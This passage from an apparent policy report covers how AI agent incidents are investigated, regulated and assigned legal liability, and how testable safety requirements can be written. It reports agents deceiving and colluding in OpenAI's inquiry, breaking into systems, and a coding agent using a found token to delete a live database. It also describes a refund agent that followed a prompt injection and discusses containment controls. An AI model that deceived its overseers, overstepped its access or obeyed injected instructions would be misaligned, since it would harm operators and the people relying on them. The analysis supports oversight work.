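The second part concerns causes. Investigators would look for training runs that had reinforced the behaviour, check whether it had emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects the full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower initial inquiries that could publish the basic facts sooner.

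METR wants investigators to have enough access to read logs, run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also search the training data with classifiers (here, models prompted to recognise a particular behaviour) to count how often something similar had happened in training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

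The OpenAI inquiry met some of these demands:

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the researchers got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The agents' actions, reasoning, deception and collusion | Covered |
| Whether the agents would have gone further | Out of scope |
| Origins in training, and whether the fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model |
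| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of training data, and ablation tests | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

It was a good example of the narrower first inquiry. But other developers most need to know how the behaviour arose in training, because their own training may be producing it too. OpenAI says it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model, which suggests a later investigator with enough authority could still have the model restored in a secure setting.

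METR's questions are mainly about models, as were the seven that OpenAI agreed to. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told a House hearing in December that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Chilson wanted the law to hold those people's companies to a standard of reasonable care, but his point also applies to safety investigations. The NTSB's Tempe investigation would have been much less useful if Uber had been able to limit it to the car's software.

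### Can an invited inquiry be independent?

Critics of the OpenAI inquiry object that the company under investigation chose the questions and could edit the answers. Senator Ed Markey argues that companies have little incentive to disclose their failures, so the public can't rely on them for a full account. Some readers of the report said no other industry would call such an inquiry independent.

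Control of scope is the more serious problem. Readers can see that a redacted report has gaps, and Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But a company that sets the scope can let investigators publish everything they find about a harmless question while keeping them from examining a damaging one. OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its own response from the inquiry, and added the question of whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was worth asking, but the answer also moved some of the responsibility to the test's designers.

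METR replies that OpenAI set "an excellent precedent" by bringing outsiders in during its own investigation and giving them more data on request. Platformer points out that no law required this. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that their work might discourage developers from inviting researchers in again. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

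That footnote is candid, and it is some of the best evidence for the critics. The researchers already had a reason to write a gentler report, even if OpenAI never demanded one. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

Even so, the public learned more than it would have without them, including an account of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's. The precedent may have had some effect, since Anthropic later offered METR longer and broader access, but Google has published no investigation of Gemini's break-ins. METR's worry about deterring companies is reasonable while access is voluntary, but it is not a reason to oppose making outside investigation compulsory.

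### What regulators can demand

A regulator can investigate without being invited, but only matters covered by the law it enforces. The main US provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the December hearing that the agency can use Section 5 to investigate how AI developers protect data, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

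The FTC is already using that power. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

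The FTC could therefore obtain OpenAI's internal emails about the missed warnings, while METR had no right to see them. But the FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law. Anyone it questions may become a witness against their employer, and it may publish little before the case ends.

The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and this access can include the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. These would test whether the Act applies to internal research models, which some lawyers doubt.

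Congress can investigate too. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident and asked for answers by 1 October. Nobody has to answer a senator's letter, but a committee can issue subpoenas. House Democrats have promised investigations when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and its possible successors

The United States has already tried a safety board for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, began work in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden, according to The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown*. Its members came from government and private companies, and it published three reviews, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, on the Lapsus$ hacking group and on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

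The Microsoft review, published in 2024, showed what such a board can add. It found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, then realised that it had no evidence for part of that explanation. The company corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked when it would.

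The board had no basis in statute, and without subpoena power it depended on companies' cooperation. It never produced a review of the SolarWinds hack, which Biden's order had assigned as its first task. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in law, and Representative Ritchie Torres planned a similar bill after a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers worldwide in 2024. Congress had passed neither when the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, during their review of Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

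Lawmakers tried again with two bills in late 2026. In September Markey proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president would appoint them for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. The board could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers and forensic experts. It would be separate from enforcement and would not assign legal fault or liability.

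Markey's board would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight, but its remit would be attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether Hugging Face would count as critical infrastructure, so the board might be unable to investigate the incident there that made it seem necessary. Its remit would almost certainly exclude the deletion of a customer's database by Replit's agent.

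The November bill has support from both parties. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported it on 18 November, after a series of technology outages, along with proposals for safeguards on the federal government's own agents. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it. The earlier board's history suggests that a successor needs subpoena power and members whom a new administration can't easily dismiss.

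### Objections to a standing board

Developers have good reasons to keep model weights and training methods secret, and a detailed report on a break-in could help other attackers, but investigators don't have to publish everything they read. The NTSB listens to cockpit voice recordings that the law forbids it to release, then publishes the relevant parts as a transcript. An AI board could treat agents' reasoning the same way and examine the weights on the developer's premises. Most importantly, the board would replace the company in deciding what the public needs to know.

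Finding experts is harder, because few people outside the leading developers know how to trace a system's behaviour back to its training, and a government salary won't attract many of them. Borrowing engineers from the company under investigation, as the NTSB does, would supply the knowledge but also some of the company's bias. Engineers from a competitor would have different biases and might learn trade secrets. A board could probably recruit enough specialists to lead investigations and hire others for particular cases, as long as it also had money for computing.

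Some lawmakers worry about duplication. Representative Eric Burlison told the December hearing that fraud, theft and unauthorised access are already illegal, and he wants to know where those laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. That is a fair test for new prohibitions, but a safety board would add none. The FTC can establish whether OpenAI broke the law without learning why its agents began looking for each other. A new board would still burden engineers if they had to give the same account to it, the FTC, the Commission and California. The investigators could reduce this by sharing logs, but the board would have to keep its interviews confidential, or engineers would become as guarded with it as with the regulators.

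The last objection is that AI incidents are too frequent and change too fast for a board to investigate. When Biden proposed the earlier cyber board, one critic said the "timelines alone" would make it almost impossible, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Representative Jim Langevin preferred to analyse pooled data from many incidents. The Tempe investigation took 20 months, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. A board could reduce the delay by publishing early findings and urgent recommendations, as the NTSB does.

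There would be too many incidents for a board to investigate them all in depth, so it would have to choose. If it had 40 investigators and each inquiry took five of them three months, it could complete 32 inquiries a year, enough to cover 4 per cent of the 800 losses of control that ten frontier developers might report. It could use 24 inquiries for the worst incidents and the other eight for incidents chosen at random from the rest. If one shared fault caused a fifth of those remaining incidents, there would be an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁸) that at least one of the eight involved it. Pooled reports could then show how far the fault had spread, so Langevin's approach would work better alongside a board than in place of one.

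## From technical cause to legal responsibility

Suppose everyone accepts the investigator's findings about the refund agent. A fake courier notice carried a hidden instruction, the vendor's filter let it through, the model followed it, and the shop had set no hourly cap. A court would still have to decide who bears the £36,000 loss, because the loss would not have been as large without all four. The decision depends on who owed a duty to whom, what each party could have foreseen, and what their contracts provide.

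### Four legal routes

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the loss. To decide how much care was due, American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a barge, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm it would prevent. An hourly cap would have cut the loss from £36,000 to £7,200. If the shop could expect such a night once in twenty years, the cap was worth 0.05 × £28,800, or £1,440 a year. If the cap would have cost £1,000 a year to run, mostly in staff time spent on genuine refunds it blocked, the shop was careless to do without it.

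The defendant must also have been able to foresee the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users can foresee the steps a task obviously requires, but not most of the hundreds of decisions an agent may make after one prompt. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Monroy's warning seems more realistic for businesses. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its exact course, and by late 2026 few companies could argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

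The independent sellers face a bigger obstacle if they sue the model developer. English courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties with no contract or other close relationship, and most American states have a similar rule.

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. But this liability normally covers only injury and property damage, and the refund agent caused neither.

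A firm can also be responsible for what others do on its behalf. Employers are responsible for wrongs their staff commit at work, and a business is usually bound by deals that its representative appeared to have authority to make. *Operational Agency* (2026) objects that software can't be a legal agent, because it isn't a legal person and its owner has less control over it than the analogy assumes. Courts can avoid this problem by treating the software as a tool, which makes the payments the shop's own acts.

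Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility for tools and human agents isn't absolute either, since it depends on what the user could foresee and guard against. They also cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which holds the system's user to a transaction unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The customers who sent the fake notice to get money they weren't owed knew the system was doing so. The shop could demand the money back from them, although pursuing 900 people for £40 each would be hard.

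How much the shop can recover from the vendor usually depends on their contract. Suppose the vendor charges £400 a month and its terms limit its liability to a year's fees. The shop can then recover at most £4,800, even if the weak filter was the main cause. English courts can strike down unreasonable limits in a business's standard terms, but a small shop may not want to pay to challenge the limit in court.

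| | Model developer | Shop (deployer) | Customer (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Weak claim, because the loss is purely financial | The missing cap is good evidence of carelessness | Anyone who knowingly used the fake notice committed fraud, which is worse |
| Strict product liability | No claim without injury or damaged property | No claim, for the same reason | No claim, because customers supply no product |
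| Responsibility for one's agents | None, because the agent was not acting for the developer | The agent's payments count as the shop's own | None, unless the customer also used an agent |
| Contract | Owes the shop what its terms promise, often very little | Owes the sellers in full | Must return money obtained by a false claim |

### The airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot.

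Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

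This was formally a negligence ruling, and negligent misstatement is one of the exceptions that allow claims for purely financial loss. But Air Canada did not say what sort of chatbot it used, and Rivers inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer, which in practice is close to strict liability. The airline also weakened its case by failing to produce evidence. It relied on contract terms without supplying them, and it offered no proof of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that this proof would not have helped it.

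The ruling has limited weight. The tort scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. But a German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check them (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). A shop whose agent wrongly promises a refund should therefore expect to have to honour it.

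### Tesla and the distracted driver

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He had been pressing the accelerator, and his car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked vehicle.

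In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a reasonable jury could find two defects in the design. Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided, limited-access highways, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere. A jury could also find that the software did too little to keep drivers attentive. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, but each time he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

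In the first of these defects, Tesla stated a limit but didn't enforce it. A vendor of software agents is in a similar position if its manual tells shops to set an hourly cap but its product runs without one.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, making its share of the compensation $42.6 million of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

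Tesla appealed, and its supporters filed briefs in July. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says that restricting Autopilot by location, monitoring drivers by camera and braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard then, and that off-lane braking could have caused other collisions. The argument is persuasive about off-lane braking but weaker about location, since Tesla had told drivers which roads were unsuitable. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced award would still be about $128 million.

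The case also depended on missing evidence. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a record of what its cameras had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs hired a hacker in 2024, who recovered it from the car's computer within minutes. Tesla then found that the record had been on its own servers. Bloom saw insufficient evidence that the company had withheld it on purpose, but ordered Tesla to repay the cost of recovering it.

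The recovered data showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at the car's speed was 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending. Neither disputed what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide how much each party was to blame.

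### Software agents in court

Rulings on agents that act by themselves are harder to find. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called the question of who must answer to consumers "wide open". California's November suit against OpenAI could produce an important decision, but because the suit is a state enforcement action, the decision may not establish what a company like Hugging Face could claim.

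A deletion in April shows how many defendants such a case could have. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent found a cloud provider's access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS could blame Anthropic for the model, Cursor for the scaffolding, or the cloud provider if it allowed one token to delete so much. All three could reply that PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it.

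In the autumn, some US senators from both parties called for a statute that would hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable if others misuse the models or the models go rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### The EU's revised product law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text, which was later corrected.

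A family might sue a company whose household agent wiped their photographs while tidying their laptop. Once the family presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate. That evidence might include the agent's trace and the company's test results. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in a form the family can understand.

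The family still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain circumstances:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
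- It presumes either or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure and the family shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The family doesn't have to explain how the model works. If an outsider can't replay the failure because the developer has replaced the model, they could reasonably rely on the last presumption.

The company can rebut all of these. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The agent's unexpected behaviour alone is not a defence, because under the directive's preamble a manufacturer is liable for a product designed so that it can develop such behaviour. Neither an attacker's hidden instruction nor a contract would reduce the company's liability to the family. If the model developer and the scaffolding vendor are both liable, the family can claim the full sum from either. In Florida,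 by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation.

The directive would not help a European shop that had the refund agent's problem. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination. Even if EU law had applied, PocketOS could not have used the directive to claim for its database.

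The law also gives the company less incentive to keep logs than it appears to. A court can presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, and a household agent would probably not be high-risk. The disclosure duty covers only evidence the company still has. A company that routinely deletes traces after a week may have nothing to disclose by the time a family sues, and could argue that it has not failed to disclose anything.

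In August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. They must rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive where they can.

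The national versions also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, and that Finland will continue to deny companies the defence that a defect was undiscoverable.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered some of the excluded losses. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Businesses and people with purely financial losses must therefore prove fault and causation under 27 sets of national rules. A job applicant rejected by a screening agent is somewhat better off, because EU employment law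 already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once there is evidence of discrimination.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers were debating who is responsible for harm done by machines long before language-model agents existed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets that condition, and so nobody to hold responsible for the harm it does.

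The usual reply is that people chose to build the machine and to use it, so society can assign duties to them or their firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this position, arguing that existing law already holds manufacturers responsible for defects and users for careless use. US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson similarly refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa.

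The reply works for compensation, because a legislature can make the shop pay for every bad refund without anyone proving that the shop could have predicted it. It works less well for blame, because a duty to pay doesn't make a careful company guilty of anything. Matthias's condition is also too strict for many agents, because people can deserve blame for failing to limit a machine they couldn't predict. The shop couldn't predict what its agent would do with a strange web page, but it could easily have limited how much money the agent paid out in an hour.

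Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a different danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system, even one with little control over it, absorbs the blame for its failure and so protects the system and its makers. The prosecution of Uber's operator after the Tempe crash fits this pattern. McGee's case fits it less well, because he had his foot on the accelerator while he looked for his phone.

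A refund clerk with ten seconds for each approval could be blamed for a failure, as Uber's operator was. Jenkins and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight offer a fair test, under which a reviewer who lacked the information or the authority to refuse a request should not be blamed.

In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. They studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database. Whether and how anyone responded depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly. The database relies on news coverage, so the study can't show what companies did privately. It still suggests that better tracing won't help victims much if nobody can compel a response.

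### Precaution and evidence under different rules

The choice of liability rule affects what companies do before anything goes wrong. Suppose the shop's contract with its sellers didn't settle the matter, and a court would find the shop, the vendor and the developer equally careless. Without a cap, the expected loss is 5 per cent of £36,000, or £1,800 a year, of which the shop would pay a third, or £600. A cap that costs £1,000 would prevent £1,440 of expected loss, but the shop's share of that saving would be only £480, so it would save money by leaving the cap out. If the shop had to bear the whole loss, it would install the cap.

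| Rule | Effect on precaution | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability based on fault | Each party takes the care a court is likely to check, but may count on others to share the cost | Logs can prove care or carelessness, so a careless firm gains by having none |
| Strict liability for the deployer | Encourages caps, and less use of agents where they are risky | The deployer needs logs to recover money from its suppliers |
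| Strict liability for the developer | Encourages better training and testing, but does little to make shops set caps | The developer wants logs that show misuse |
| Compulsory insurance | Depends on whether careful firms pay lower premiums | Insurers can refuse cover without logs |

Fault-based liability also leaves the victim to bear the loss when everyone has been careful, because nobody was negligent. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to outsiders. *Acting with AI* (2026) would keep fault-based liability where courts can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned their actions, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where that evidence is unavailable. Such a rule could also improve record-keeping, because a company would need its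 logs to argue that it had been careful.

For the refund agent, strict liability for the shop that deployed it seems the best starting point, because the sellers didn't choose the agent or its limits and can't inspect them. The shop should be able to recover from the vendor, or the vendor would have little reason to repair its filter. But if the shop could pass on the whole loss, it would have little reason to set a cap. A court could avoid this by letting the shop recover only the £7,200 that would have been lost even with a sensible cap, and leaving it with the other £28,800. The vendor's liability limit would need to be high enough to cover the £7,200.

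Strict liability works badly against a company that can't pay. A start-up with £50,000 in the bank has little financial reason to prevent a £5 million loss, because it would go bankrupt long before paying most of it. Compulsory insurance deals with this. Under one model in *The Agent Economy* (2026), the insurer pays the victim first and then seeks the money from whoever was liable. Insurers would then have their own reasons to demand good logs and investigate.

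Insurance is hard to sell when many customers depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing £36,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than twenty. If a single fault causes all the losses at once, it pays nothing in most years and £36 million about once a century. The average cost is £360,000 a year either way, but only an insurer with very large reserves could survive the bad year. Governments that make this insurance compulsory may therefore have to cover the most extreme losses themselves, or require each policyholder to cap what its agents can lose.

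## Writing requirements that can be tested

An insurer that requires every shop to cap its agent's losses must be able to check that the caps work. An assessor cannot check a requirement such as "The agent must fail safely". A testable requirement needs a measurable condition, a test, a pass mark, a list of the evidence to keep and a list of the changes that require a new test.

Many proposals don't make their requirements specific enough to test. Cheng and colleagues, for example, describe four stages through which an agent could gain autonomy, with each advance depending on demonstrated reliability. An assessor couldn't apply that requirement until someone decided how many tasks the agent must complete and how many errors are too many.

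### Three requirements for the refund agent

| | Limit the loss | Identify the deployer | Rebuild a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A fault costs at most £1,200 before the agent stops paying | An outsider with only a payment reference reaches someone who can halt the agent within four hours | An engineer new to the system can list every step of a run from the logs alone, within a working day |
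| Test | Plant faults in a copy that uses a dummy payment service, without warning the night staff | People with no link to the shop try at random times, including nights and weekends | The assessor stages 20 runs, records them separately and gives the engineer only the shop's logs |
| Pass mark | No planted fault costs more than £1,200 | At least 19 of 20 attempts succeed | Every payment, tool reply, version and approval is correct in all 20 runs |
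| Evidence to keep | Each fault, and the times of the payments and the halt | The time of each request and reply | The engineer's account and the assessor's recording |
| Test again after a change to | The model, prompt, payment tool or cap | The shop's contacts, credentials or payment company | The logger, the tools or the storage period |

The £1,200 is one hour of full-value refunds under a cap of 20 an hour, so the shop also has to halt the agent quickly. Suppose the cap resets on the hour and staff need 45 minutes to halt the agent. A fault planted at 1.05 costs £1,200, but one planted at 1.50 costs £2,400, because the agent can issue 20 refunds before two o'clock and another 20 after it. A shop that tested only at five past the hour would pass even though its cap doesn't meet the requirement.

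The number of faults to plant depends on what is supposed to stop them. Ordinary code enforces the cap in the same way every time, so varied faults, such as blank delivery dates, a fake courier notice or two requests at the same instant, reveal more than repeats of one fault. If the halt depends on a model's judgement, repeats matter too. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is

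1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system passes all 30 of its trials, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 9.5 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, which is practical with a dummy payment service but not if each trial wakes the night staff.

The identification test requires a person who can halt the agent, because a name or an address may not be enough. For example, OpenAI notified the Australian government of a breach by writing to a general inbox. Twenty attempts are rather few, because a shop that responds in time to only 80 per cent of requests has a 7 per cent chance of passing, while one that responds in time to 95 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of failing. Some of the callers should also ask for a customer's details, which the shop should refuse to give.

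Rebuilding a run means establishing what happened, and a rerun doesn't have to produce the same words. Staged runs can't show whether the shop logs all its real runs, so the assessor should also pick payments at random from the payment company's records and look for the matching logs. A sample taken from the shop's own logs can't reveal a missing run, because it includes only runs that were logged. Anthropic's first review missed an incident for a similar reason, because its search left out some tests.

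Robotics engineers have more practice at this kind of conversion. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a robotic arm that grasps space debris. The engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic, covering matters such as the choice of grasping point, the force applied and collision avoidance. They then injected faults, which monitors detected while the system ran. The limits of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. A refund agent that passes tests with a dummy payment service could likewise fail with the real one, so the shop should also make a few small payments to confirm that the live service enforces the cap.

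### NIST's practices

The US has no binding standard for agents. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, NIST produces voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry will write. It also supports open protocols and researches security tests and agent identity, including through the identity project described earlier.

The most detailed guidance on failures is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.) The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. The agencies recommend that companies limit each agent's access, build a way to stop it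 quickly, and have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They also recommend running drills, working with outside auditors, and verifying containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

An assessor could check whether a company had done most of these things, but would need more detail to judge whether it had done them well. Under the practices, companies are to set their own criteria and severity scores, and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scoring as an area for future work.

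The central definition is also hard to test. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed. The 900 refunds would fall outside the definition if a fake courier notice caused them, but might fall inside it if the agent ignored the shop's policy without any prompting. The shop couldn't tell which until someone had investigated. A condition based on the loss is better for testing because it applies whatever the cause.

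Other NIST work is still in progress. In May, more than 400 people attended a workshop on managing AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, the agency still has to update its main guidelines on responding to computer security incidents and clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the work. NIST (2026) has also drafted a classification of attacks on agents, which could help assessors decide which faults to plant. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

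### Singapore's test kit

Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that IMDA updated its voluntary framework for agents on 20 May 2026, four months after launching it, and added case studies and advice on third-party agents and multi-agent systems.

In October IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents. It covers both the result an agent reached and how it got there (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. Both matter because a refund agent could pay the right customer after improperly reading another customer's file.

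The kit is closer to a test procedure than the other official documents, but the deployer still has to choose the pass marks. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to adjust the amount of testing and the thresholds to the system's purpose. That is reasonable for a kit meant to cover uses from refunds to medical records. But two shops can both report that they passed when one allowed a loss of £1,200 and the other £50,000, so a report should always state the threshold. In November a minister told Parliament that Singapore was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

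### Europe's first harmonised standard

European harmonised standards have the most legal effect. The Commission announced the first one for high-risk AI on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, and its reference now appears in the EU's Official Journal. Once the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin, providers that follow the standard will be presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers, but no others. Providers may use another method if they show that it works.

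A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who approves a design change and how it handles complaints. As with ISO 27001, meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a shop's refund agent has a cap on refunds. The logging standards that would support the rebuilding test are still drafts.

### Raftari's cycle and layers

Raftari ties permission to evidence more closely than the official documents do. The proposal is a five-stage cycle: anticipate what could go wrong, constrain the agent, verify the constraints, monitor and intervene, and learn from failures before authorising more work. Each stage must produce the evidence that permits the next. After an incident, the agent may resume only when a supervised attack on the corrected system has failed.

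Five layers of protection accompany the cycle. In the first, the operator gives each run a signed, machine-readable list of what the agent may do, and gives the agent an authorised way to give up. The other layers are minimal tools and credentials, containment outside the agent's control, monitoring of actions and their effects, and a response team with the authority to halt every related run.

Raftari also suggests scoring the protections from 0 to 1 and combining the scores. Suppose the shop scores 0.95 for scope, identity, network, storage and monitoring, but 0.6 for response because nobody is on duty at night. One method takes the lowest score, 0.6. Another multiplies all six, which gives 0.46, but is valid only if the protections fail independently. The lowest score is more useful to the shop because it identifies the protection that needs fixing. Neither result means much unless the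 six scores come from tests.

The proposal has no legal force and nobody has tested it, as Raftari acknowledges. Unusually for this field, though, it includes seven hypotheses and describes results that would count against it. Raftari predicts, for example, that:

- limits enforced by software will prevent more unauthorised actions than written instructions do
- letting agents give up after repeated failures will reduce attempts to break out of impossible tasks, without much reducing success on possible ones
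- stop thresholds fixed in advance will shorten the time from detecting a problem to containing it.

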